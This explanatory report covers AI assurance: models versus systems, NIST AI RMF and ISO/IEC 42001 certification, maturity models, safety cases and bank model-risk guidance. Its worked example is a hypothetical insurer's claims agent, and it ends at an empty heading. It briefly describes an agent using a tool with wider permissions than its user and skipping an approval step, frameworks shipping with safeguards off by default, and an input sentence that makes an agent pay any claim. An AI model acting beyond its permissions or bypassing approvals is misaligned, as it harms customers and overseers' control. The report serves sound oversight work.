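# How organisations show that deployed AI systems are safe: governance maturity and assurance

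## What counts as evidence that a deployed AI system is safe

AI assurance is the work of giving others justified confidence in a claim about an AI system through evidence they can examine. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks, and communicating the findings. Boards, customers, insurers and regulators ask for assurance because they want to know whether the chatbot, screening tool or claims handler that an organisation runs is safe. They get very different kinds of answers. One organisation may send its responsible-AI policy, another a certificate or test score from its supplier, and a third the results of tests it ran on its own system last week. To judge these answers, a reader needs to know some terms and ask four questions.

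### Models, products and systems in use

Many safety claims concern a model, but organisations deploy systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture that arranges them. A system is one or more models together with an interface for receiving inputs and delivering outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user message, is therefore part of the system, not the model, as is a database in which the system looks up documents. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the definitions ambiguous about where the model ends and the rest of the system begins.

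A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the system's developers rather than the underlying model, because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour. The same model might not have produced such material in another application.

A company that sells a finished product has already made choices of this sort, and its customer makes more. A hospital or an insurer connects the product to its own records, writes its own instructions, decides what it may do without approval, and deploys it to its own staff and the public it serves. Two organisations that buy the same product therefore run different systems. System-specific evidence covers the system as one organisation has configured it and uses it, which makes such evidence hard to standardise. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*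 (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a participant at workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025 complained that every use needed its own metrics, which made common monitoring tools difficult to build.

A developer trains the model, a supplier provides the model or the finished product, and a deployer puts the system to use, whether it built the system or bought it. One company can play all three roles. The EU's AI Act uses its own terms, which are defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A "provider" develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. Under the Act, the provider also sets a system's "intended purpose" through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a deployer has a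 different purpose, the supplier's tests may well not cover it.

Evidence about a model and evidence about its deployment do not replace each other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits for developers of the most capable models and leave aside companies that only deploy them. They argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. But they add that high-risk settings need their own assessments at the point of deployment.

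### Policies, controls and evidence

A policy sets out what should happen, a control makes it happen, and evidence shows that it did. Suppose a company's policy requires a person to approve every automated payment above £5,000. The control is the payment software, which holds any larger payment until a named member of staff releases it. The evidence might be a month of release records or, better still, a test in which someone tried to make a £6,000 payment without approval and the software blocked it.

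Financial auditors have long-established rules for judging evidence, and these carry over well to AI systems. Under *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, only asking a company's staff whether a control works is never enough to conclude that it does. Watching staff operate the control is better, but it covers only that moment, and people may behave differently with an auditor in the room. An auditor can also carry out the control independently, which is known as reperformance. The standard's rule that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality deserves to be better known among people who assemble AI compliance files, because ten policies are no better than one as proof that anybody follows them.

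The terms testing, certification and audit also cause confusion because people use them loosely. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. A test does not include an attestation, which is a formal statement that the thing meets its requirements (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer). Someone has to review the test report, decide whether it is sufficient evidence that the requirements are met, and then issue the attestation. Periodic checks afterwards, called surveillance, can support the attestation's continuing validity. Certification, according to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page, is written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. (ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes standards but does not certify anyone.) An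 audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, is a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to establish whether its information is accurate or whether it meets the applicable standards.

A test score is a measurement that someone still has to interpret, and a certificate is a judgement about whether the requirements the certifier applied were met. Neither is enough to establish whether a particular system is safe.

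### Four questions

Anyone who receives a piece of evidence can ask whether it is about this system, whether it is current, whether it bears on the harm in question, and whether anyone but the owner has checked it. Auditors use similar criteria. Under AS 1105, the relevance of evidence depends on how directly a procedure tests the claim, on its timing and on its level of detail, while reliability depends partly on whether the source is independent of the company.

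Collecting evidence about the wrong object is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the wrong object is usually closely related to the right one. Brundage and colleagues call this abstraction error, which means treating a part or a simplified version as if it were enough to judge the whole. The reverse can also happen, when evidence about the whole is treated as enough to judge a part. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues observe that this remedy changed the system, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

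Evidence of safety is current if it applies to the version, data and use that exist now. Its age in months is a poor guide, because an update may make a week-old test worthless, while a year-old test may still hold if neither the system nor its work has changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour changes. They want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when one of them fails. Even without an update, a system can drift, meaning that its inputs, behaviour or error rate change over time. For example, an insurance system that has processed mostly burst-pipe claims may receive unfamiliar ones after a flood.

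A test is evidence of safety only for the harms it covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe, when the standard used to test it covers the cord but not the heating element. Even if the test is recent, honest and done on that very pot, the buyer still doesn't know whether the pot is safe. AI systems can fail in many ways. Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. A good result in one category doesn't rule out a bad one in another. AS 1105 also distinguishes procedures that look for overstatement from those that look for understatement, because a check that catches one kind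 of error can miss the opposite kind.

NIST classes assessors as first party (generally the supplier), second party (generally the purchaser or user) or independent third party. Evidence is more reliable when the assessor is more independent of the system's owner, but independence doesn't make the evidence more relevant or guarantee that the assessor is competent. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of assurance services on the British market as unclear and notes that assurers often lack access to the information they need.

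### An insurer and its four papers

A hypothetical insurer has bought an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools and taking actions. The agent reads home-insurance claims, checks each customer's cover, and pays or refuses the claim. Last month it paid 3,600 of 4,000 claims and refused 400. The board worries most about wrongful refusals, such as a family with valid cover getting nothing for a flooded kitchen. When asked to show that the agent is safe, the managers produce four documents.

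| Paper | About this system? | Current? | Bears on wrongful refusals? | Checked by anyone but its owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's responsible-AI policy | No, it covers all the insurer's AI | In force, but it records no results | As an aim only | No |
| The supplier's management-system certificate | No, it covers the supplier's organisation | While valid, for procedures only | Indirectly at best | Yes, by a certification body |
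| The supplier's launch benchmark score | In part: same product, different set-up | Only if nothing has changed since launch | Not separately | No |
| A checked sample of last month's claims | Yes | Until something changes | In part | No |

Suppose the policy requires a person to review every refusal. This requirement provides a standard to hold the agent to, but the board cannot tell from it whether anyone reviewed any of last month's 400 refusals, or what the reviewers found.

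The certificate is independent evidence, because an outside body assessed the supplier against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The assessment covered the supplier's documented policies, responsibilities, risk processes and reviews. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department, and a new firm may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operational. The insurer should therefore check the certificate's scope first, since the team that maintains the claims agent may fall outside it. Even if the certificate covers the whole supplier, the insurer still won't know the agent's error rate on its own claims.

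The benchmark score at least measures behaviour. Say the supplier reported at launch, fourteen months ago, that the agent decided 96 per cent of a standard set of test claims correctly. The supplier chose the configuration and ran the test itself, on a version that it may since have replaced. Rao and colleagues stress that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that the same input can produce different outputs. The score also doesn't show how many of the errors were wrongful refusals, the harm that the board cares about. If the 4 per cent error rate carried over to the insurer's own claims, anywhere from none to 160 customers a month would be going without money they were owed, depending on how many errors were wrongful refusals rather than overpayments.

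The last of the four papers, the sample, is by some way the best. The insurer's senior claims handlers drew 200 of last month's 4,000 claims at random, decided them afresh without seeing the agent's answers, and disagreed with it on six. If the handlers were right each time, the agent erred in 3 per cent of the sample. Allowing only for chance in the sampling, the true rate for the month could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 per cent, or roughly 45 to 255 claims.

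A random sample of 200 claims would still include only about 20 refusals, because one claim in ten was refused. Even if the handlers agreed with the agent on all 20, many of the month's refusals could be wrong. If 14 per cent were wrong, affecting 56 customers, a random sample of 20 would contain no wrong refusals about one time in twenty. A second random sample, drawn only from the refusals, would address this with little extra work. Picking out refusals that look suspicious might reveal more mistakes, but AS 1105 forbids auditors to project results from hand-picked items onto the whole population, and the same logic applies here.

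The evidence has two more gaps. First, if the supplier changed the model on the first of this month, the sample describes an agent that is no longer in use. Second, the handlers work for the insurer. The insurer's findings have some independence from the supplier, because it is a purchaser checking someone else's product, but to its customers and regulator it is a first party reporting on its own operation. The certificate does not make the findings more independent, because the certifier checked something else.

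People who work on assurance disagree about which kind of documentation to strengthen. Some put the organisation's governance first. Others want a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. Others rely on independent auditors, whose findings carry more or less weight depending on the level of assurance. They disagree partly about facts: what surveys of governance maturity measure, why weaker evidence is so common, whether a supplier's assurances can replace the deployer's own tests, how long the results of a launch test stay valid, and whether human oversight can keep pace with systems that act with less approval.

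## The case for governing the organisation

The claims agent is probably not the only AI system the insurer runs. The fraud team may have one that flags suspicious claims, the marketing team may have another that drafts emails, and some employees may be pasting customers' letters into a chatbot the IT department doesn't know about. The board learns nothing about these other systems from a careful test of the claims agent. People who put governance first start from this problem. They think safe systems mostly come from well-run organisations, so a board should look first at how the organisation chooses, checks and corrects all of its AI.

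### Why the organisation comes first

Suppose the insurer runs 200 AI systems, and a serious test of one takes a specialist two weeks. Testing them all once would take that specialist about eight years, and most of the results would be out of date by the end. The insurer could spend an afternoon writing a rule that no AI system may refuse to pay a customer without a person's review. That rule would cover all 200 systems and any that the insurer buys next year.

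Shared rules can also prevent failures that a test of the model would miss. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that looks up a superseded company policy, relies on a note that another team left in its memory, uses a tool with wider permissions than the employee it works for, and skips an approval step. The model may have followed its instructions exactly. Sure proposes one layer of controls shared by all applications, so that each team doesn't have to work out access, approval and record-keeping by itself. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

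Someone also has to act on test results. If a test on Saturday morning shows that the claims agent is refusing valid flood claims, the finding helps nobody until someone with the authority to do so switches the agent off. An organisation knows whom to call if it has named an owner for each system.

Testing also costs money and delays launches, and the people who want the launch often outrank the people who want the test. A test programme that depends on one keen engineer will end when the engineer leaves or the budget shrinks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft on technology risk in general, puts governance at the centre of risk management partly so that the work gets oversight and resources from senior leadership. This is probably the hardest part of the case to answer, because safety cases and independent audits also need someone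 to pay for them and someone with the power to act on what they reveal.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

The best-known description of how to do all this is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST released for voluntary use in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks down into 72 outcomes that an organisation should aim for. In December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence"), whose emblem shows the same four functions.

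Govern has 19 of them, which concern the organisation as a whole. The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, documents who is responsible for what, trains its staff, and has executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It also plans for failures in high-risk systems it buys from others. At the insurer, the inventory would list the claims agent, the claims director as its owner, and a plan for handling claims by hand if the agent fails.

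In Map, the organisation establishes the context of a particular system: its purpose, its users, the laws that apply, the people it could harm, and the parts that come from other companies. It also decides how much risk it will tolerate. The insurer might write down that a wrongful refusal can leave a family unable to repair its home, and that it will accept at most one wrongful refusal in a hundred. By the end of Map, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

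Measure is the largest function, with 22 outcomes. The organisation picks metrics for the most significant risks first and records any risks it cannot or will not measure. It tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, in conditions similar to real use, and involves people who did not build it. The sample of refusals that the insurer's board needs would be part of Measure.

Under Manage, the organisation uses the measurements to decide what to do. If the sample shows that five refusals in a hundred are wrong and the insurer tolerates only one, it must act. The claims director might stop the agent from refusing claims until the supplier has fixed the fault. The function's outcomes include a monitoring plan with a way for people to appeal, and clear responsibility for deactivating a system that does not work as intended.

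According to NIST, the govern function applies to all of an organisation's AI risk management, while the other three functions can be applied to specific systems. Those three contain 53 of the 72 outcomes. A company that has written a policy and appointed a committee has therefore started on the govern function but may have done nothing about the rest. It could still tell its customers that it uses the framework, because NIST lets users select the parts that suit them and says that the actions are not a checklist. A customer who wants more than the company's own claim needs a standard with fixed requirements and an outsider to check them.

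### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO (2023) wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services, whatever its size. CEN, the European standards body, adopted the text unchanged in March 2026. An organisation that wants to conform works through roughly these steps:

1. It sets the scope of its management system, meaning the activities and parts of the organisation that the system covers.
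2. Its top management issues an AI policy, provides the resources, and assigns responsibility for meeting the standard and for reporting on performance.
3. It sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the risks of its AI, chooses controls, and assesses the effects on individuals and society.
4. It lists the controls in a "statement of applicability", with its reasons for including or excluding each one. An annex supplies a reference list, from which the organisation can drop controls and to which it can add its own.
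5. It operates the controls with competent staff and keeps records.
6. It monitors and measures the results, audits itself, and has top management review the findings.
7. It corrects whatever fails to meet the requirements, and removes the cause.

The third step matters most to anyone who later relies on the certificate. The organisation must distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it chooses its own criteria, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. Two suppliers of claims agents could both conform even if one tolerated one wrongful refusal in every hundred and the other tolerated ten, provided that each could justify its choice and followed its own process.

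The standard does address individual systems. When several are in scope, the organisation considers their uses and opportunities for each system or for groups of systems. However, ISO explains on its web page that the standard offers a way of managing AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

### How a certifier checks it

A certification body audits the company against the standard, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the rules that certification bodies must follow. Some of these rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all management systems, and the rest come from ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI.

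The company proposes a scope in its application, and the certifier must make sure it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study the documents, learn how the management system is designed, and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2 they check whether the company has put the management system into effect and follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch people at work and read a sample of the records. The final report must include a disclaimer that the audit relied on sampling.

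People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. Before they can grant it, the company must correct any major failure to meet the requirements, and the certifier must verify the correction. For minor failures, an acceptable plan to correct them is enough, so a newly certified company may still have known faults to fix. The auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole management system. In the third year they carry out a fuller recertification audit.

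ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), is mainly about the certifier's competence and independence. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not carry out their internal audits. Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and some previous audit experience. Until the end of 2027, an audit team leader can qualify with experience of information-security audits instead of AI audits.

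One year is a low bar for someone who may have to judge whether a supplier's tests of a claims agent were any good. The rules partly make up for this by requiring the audit team as a whole to have the competence its scope requires, and by allowing technical experts to help. The auditors may also have to work without some of the evidence. Before the audit, the client says which information it considers too sensitive to show, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

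### What a certificate establishes about one system

The scope statement must identify the activities, products and services covered at each site, and the certificate must give the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. A supplier that builds its claims agent in Dublin might hold a certificate that covers only "customer analytics software, Leeds".

If the scope does cover the agent, the insurer can conclude that a competent outsider found a working process at the supplier for assessing AI risks, choosing controls, monitoring the results and correcting faults. It can also conclude that the supplier should have considered the risks of the agent, either on its own or as part of a group.

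The insurer cannot conclude from the certificate that anyone outside the supplier has tested the agent, and the certificate does not give the error rate the supplier would accept. The auditors did not examine the insurer's own configuration. They may not have seen the version in use today, because a client has to report changes that could affect its management system, and the examples in the rules, such as new owners, new key managers and major changes of process, do not include replacing the model inside a product. Under the same rules, a management-system audit is not a legal compliance audit, so a certificate does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act.

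The rules are quite strict about separating the certification of organisations from that of products. Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and a certified company may not suggest that the certifier has approved a product. A sales brochure that calls the claims agent "ISO 42001 certified" breaks this rule. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, covers the certification of AI products.

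A certificate can bear on results in one way: ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the supplier has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. Those objectives might include a target for wrongful refusals, or only a target to train all staff by June, so a buyer learns more from a certificate by also asking for the objectives and the statement of applicability.

### Where maturity levels come from

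Managers often want to know how far their organisation has progressed, which a pass-or-fail certificate doesn't show. Maturity models rate organisations on a scale of levels, and most derive from a scheme for judging software contractors.

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense was buying a lot of software that arrived late, over budget and full of faults. It funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Watts Humphrey led work on a way to tell good contractors from bad ones before signing a contract. Humphrey borrowed from the quality expert Philip Crosby, who had described five stages companies go through as they learn to manage quality. The institute published the result in 1991 as the Capability Maturity Model, which grades a contractor's process for making software, on the theory that a better process will produce better software.

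| Level | Name | What the organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Succeeds, when it does, through individual effort |
| 2 | Repeatable | Plans and tracks projects well enough to repeat earlier successes |
| 3 | Defined | Uses one documented process across the organisation |
| 4 | Managed | Controls the process and product quality with numbers |
| 5 | Optimising | Uses those numbers to keep improving |

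The levels are staged, meaning that an organisation has to meet all the requirements of one level before it can claim the next. The order makes some sense, because a common process has to come before serious measurement. Figures on how well a process works mean little if every team follows a different one.

Managers like a maturity scale because a board can understand "we are at level two" without knowing how a language model works. The next level gives the board a list of things to do and a reason to fund them. The board can also compare the organisation's score with those of competitors or with its own from last year. The consultancy McKinsey now scores companies' AI maturity this way.

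This staging is a problem for anyone looking for evidence of safety, though, because the software model introduced quantitative quality control only at level four. An AI scale built on the same plan could place an organisation at level three, which sounds respectable, based on good documents and very few test results.

### What the Cloud Security Alliance survey can show

If good governance does make AI safer, organisations with better governance ought to have better results. The evidence that advocates cite includes a 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body that promotes security practices, and Google Cloud. It collected answers online from 300 IT and security professionals. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025) reports that 26 per cent had comprehensive policies on AI security, while another 64 per cent had partial guidelines or were still developing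 policies. The groups differed widely:

| Share of organisations | Comprehensive policies | Partial guidelines | Policies in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters of AI agents | 46% | 25% | 12% |
| Have tested AI for security work | 70% | 43% | 39% |
| Train staff on AI tools | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| Respondent confident in protecting AI systems | 48% | 23% | 16% |

The Cloud Security Alliance interprets these figures as cause and effect, calling governance a "maturity multiplier" that brings faster adoption and better risk management. Gaps this wide are probably not due to chance, even though 26 per cent of 300 is only 78 people. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether governance or adoption came first. A company that has started to use agents has an urgent reason to write a policy about them. A large bank is also likely to have more policies, training and AI projects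 than a small manufacturer simply because it has more money and stricter regulators.

The link with training is even weaker evidence, because training is itself part of good governance. It is one of the outcomes under NIST's govern function, so it is unsurprising to find more of it in organisations with comprehensive policies.

More importantly, none of the four rows measures safety. Faster adoption of agents could increase harm as easily as reduce it, and confidence may or may not be justified. To support the claim that governance makes systems safer, a study would have to compare outcomes such as wrongful decisions or security incidents in organisations with and without comprehensive policies, preferably both before and after the policies were adopted.

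The sponsors also had an interest in the answer. SecurityBrief UK's *Strong AI governance drives faster secure adoption* (2025) reports that Google commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's article recommends two governance frameworks, one from the Alliance and one from Google. The figures are still reasonable evidence that policies, training and AI projects tend to occur together, and that comprehensive governance need not halt AI projects, as some managers fear it will.

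### Good processes and failing systems

The main objection to the governance view is that an organisation can have every process in place while its systems fail. For example, one tired employee at an insurer might review last month's 400 refused claims in an afternoon, at about half a minute each, and uphold every refusal. The log would show that a person reviewed them all, as the insurer's policy requires, but families with flooded kitchens would still get nothing. Some organisations may adopt such procedures largely for show, which sociologists call symbolic compliance, but this insurer could be sincere.

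Supporters of governance know about this problem. Sure calls it "policy drift" when constraints exist in documents but never reach the running system. ISO notes under its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

They reply that an organisation that behaves like this has not followed the standards, which require measurement. NIST calls for systems to be tested before deployment and regularly in operation. ISO/IEC 42001 has separate clauses on measurement, internal audit and management review, and ISO's definition of performance covers the results of using AI systems as well as those of the management system. NIST's comparison of the two documents matches its own outcome on monitoring systems in production with the ISO clause on measurement. An internal auditor who did the job properly would notice that half a minute is too short to review a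 refusal, and would decide some of the cases again.

The reply is right that governance is more than paperwork, and it explains why an organisation with a sincere governance programme should find out about a failing agent sooner than one without. But even on this account, the organisation discovers the failure by measuring the system. The policy, the committee and the audit schedule make that measurement more likely, but they cannot predict its result.

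Outsiders also rarely see the measurements. The rules in the NABCB checklist require the certifier to keep what it learns about a client confidential, except for what the client makes public or agrees to release. The insurer gets a certificate from its supplier but not the internal audit findings or monitoring results, though it can ask for them. A supplier whose certificate covers the claims agent should have recent monitoring results for it, and should explain why if it cannot produce any.

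## The case for a safety argument about each system

Suppose the supplier does produce its monitoring results, and they show that only one refusal in two hundred is wrong across all the insurers that use its claims agent. But this insurer mostly covers old houses near rivers, and it has told the agent to refuse claims for damage that built up gradually. Flood damage in an old house can look a lot like gradual damp, so one in ten of this insurer's refusals could be wrong even if the supplier's figure is accurate.

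Supporters of safety cases think this problem is general. In their view, a system is safe or unsafe only in a particular use, so the evidence has to concern that system in that use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper by researchers at the University of York, adopts a definition that the UK Ministry of Defence wrote for its own equipment, which requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A supplier that doesn't know the application or the environment can't finish such a case, however good its tests are.

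*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 public AI agent projects, including seven frameworks and toolkits that other companies use to build their own agents. Six of the seven fell short of the study's safety baseline as shipped. Three of those six fell short only because a safeguard they offer is switched off by default: human approval of the agent's actions in one, a limit on the number of steps in another, and isolation of the code that the agent runs in the third. Two companies could therefore build on the same framework and have different safeguards, depending on whether each changed the default setting.

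### Safety cases on nuclear sites and railways

British nuclear operators write safety cases as a condition of their site licences. A safety case must justify an operation before it starts and identify the limits within which the plant must run, such as a maximum temperature. Operators turn those limits into rules for the control room and review the case periodically as the plant ages. This makes the document useful to the people who run the reactor as well as to the regulator.

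Railway signalling shows how a supplier and a user can share the work. Under the European standard EN 50129, a manufacturer can write a generic safety case for a product, such as a controller for a set of points, and many railways can reuse it. The installation at a particular junction still needs its own case. That case may rely on the manufacturer's, but someone has to show that the junction meets the conditions the manufacturer attached. The standard also requires the case to include reports on quality management and safety management as well as technical evidence. Supporters of safety cases can therefore accept most of the argument for good governance while denying that evidence about the organisation is enough.

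*Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists cars that use machine learning, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the newer uses of safety cases. It counts the most capable AI systems as safety-critical in deployments where a failure could kill someone or seriously damage property. A claims agent is less hazardous than a reactor, so its safety case can be much shorter.

### A small safety case for the claims agent

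A safety case starts with a top claim that evidence could disprove. The insurer's top claim can be that no more than 1 in 100 of the refusals that reach customers is wrongful, since that is the limit it has decided to tolerate. "The claims agent is safe" would not work as a top claim, because nobody could say what would disprove it.

The context comes next and specifies what the claim is about. In this example, it would include the version of the agent, the insurer's instructions to it, the records it can read, and the kind of insurance claims it handles (home, about 4,000 a month). It would also define a wrongful refusal, perhaps as the refusal of a claim that a senior claims handler with the full file would have paid in whole or in part. Without this definition, the insurer could meet its target by deciding afterwards that awkward cases didn't count.

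The insurer then breaks the top claim into sub-claims that it can check separately. For each one it gives the evidence and the main reason to doubt it. The figures here are invented:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts few wrongful refusals | Senior handlers decided 300 randomly chosen refusals afresh, without seeing the agent's reasons, and found 9 wrong | The handlers may misread the same policy clause as the agent |
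| Reviewers catch most of them | A manager slipped 100 known wrongful refusals into the review queue, and the reviewers caught 92 | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| No refusal goes out unreviewed | Testers tried to send refusals past the review step, and the software blocked every attempt | They used a test copy, whose settings may differ from the live ones |
| The insurer will notice if any of this changes | Handlers repeat the sample monthly, and the supplier's contract requires notice of updates | A month is a long time, and the supplier may forget |

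The argument is the reasoning that connects the sub-claims to the top claim, and here it is mostly arithmetic. The agent drafts 400 refusals a month. At the rates in the table, 12 of them are wrong and the reviewers let about one through. Sampling error could make both rates worse than they look, so the insurer should also repeat the calculation with the pessimistic end of each. That gives about 21 wrongful drafts, of which three get through, which is still below 1 in 100 of the roughly 380 refusals that reach customers.

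But the arithmetic assumes that reviewers catch the agent's real errors as often as the planted ones. That assumption could fail if the agent misreads the clause on gradual damage and the insurer trained its reviewers to read it the same way. If they miss half of the 12 wrongful drafts, six families don't get their money and the top claim is false. The assumption is the weakest point in the case, so the insurer should state it plainly in the document and explain what it will do about it. For instance, a lawyer who has never worked with the claims team could decide some of the gradual-damage cases.

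A tired employee who upholds 400 refusals in an afternoon would probably miss nearly all of the errors planted to test reviewers. A policy that requires human review doesn't by itself prompt anyone to run this test, but a sub-claim that reviewers catch most errors does, because someone has to supply evidence for it.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

The insurer could also test its top claim directly by having the handlers make fresh decisions on a sample of refusals that the reviewers have already approved. The sample size depends on the failure rate the insurer wants to rule out.

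If the true rate of wrongful refusals is p, the chance that one randomly chosen refusal is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5 per cent, finding no wrongful refusals among the n would be surprising, so that result lets the insurer rule out a rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence. The borderline case is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the solution for small p is approximately p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

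| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them at 400 refusals a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a month |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Seven and a half months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | More than six years |

These figures hold only if the handlers find no wrongful refusals. If they find one, the insurer needs about 475 trials, instead of 300, to support the claim of 1 in 100. The insurer should expect this, because even if the true rate is only 1 in 400, a sample of 300 will contain at least one wrongful refusal more than half the time.

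The rule also assumes that the trials represent the real work and that the system stays the same throughout. Thirty thousand burst-pipe claims provide very little evidence about how an agent handles flood claims, and suppliers are unlikely to leave an agent unchanged for six years. The rule doesn't work against an attacker either. A fraudster who finds a sentence that makes the agent pay any claim will put it in every claim, so its rarity in ordinary letters offers no protection.

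Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a failure rate is very low. Aviation regulators expect any failure that would probably destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or one aircraft flying for about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers therefore argue from the design as well as from tests. They show that no single fault can cause such a failure, that the back-up systems don't share a weakness, and that each part is reliable enough. Their certification file serves a similar purpose to a safety case, though it isn't usually called one.

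The best reason to want an argument as well as a test score is probably that an argument can show that harm is limited even when nobody can measure the error rate. An insurer that needs a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 can't show it by sampling, but it can change the system so that it no longer has to. For instance, it could stop the agent from refusing claims above £5,000, or pay for emergency repairs while a disputed claim is open. Each change limits the harm from an error, and the insurer can explain in the safety case why the limit holds.

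### Banks already do much of this

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. For years US regulators have expected banks to check each important model separately. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011 and describes the practice roughly as follows.

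1. The bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing.
2. It validates a model, normally before first use, by examining the design, the data and the assumptions, and by comparing the model's outputs with what really happened.
3. It monitors the model as products, customers or markets change, and adjusts or rebuilds it if performance slips.
4. Throughout, experts who are independent enough to be objective criticise the model. The regulators call this "effective challenge", and they want these critics to have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

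The regulators share the safety-case researchers' premise, noting that similar models may present different risks at different banks. They also apply the principles to models that a bank buys. A supplier may withhold its code and data, but the bank should still learn how the model was designed, monitor it, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. For the insurer, this would mean testing the claims agent on the insurer's own claims, regardless of what the supplier has certified.

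The bank guidance also addresses the objection that testing each system takes too much work, by matching the effort to what is at stake. A bank may only need to list and monitor a model that matters little. If only ten of the insurer's 200 AI systems could do serious harm, a specialist could test those in 20 weeks instead of spending eight years on all of them. The insurer does need a good inventory to find those ten, which is one reason to start with governance.

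The guidance is a limited precedent for AI agents, though. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast, so the guidance covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that moves customers' money. It is also unenforceable. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to work out the risks of agents for themselves.

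One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since filled part of the gap. On 4 November 2026 it published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not on technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. For assurance, examiners look for evidence from testing, documentation, supplier checks and internal audit that controls continue to work. The framework supplements existing practice, and according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no supervisory expectations for banks.

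Model validation at banks shows that organisations can routinely gather evidence on each important system, including those they bought. Measuring how much harm this prevents would require comparing validated and unvalidated models, and the regulators offer no such comparison.

### AgentStripes and the strength of evidence

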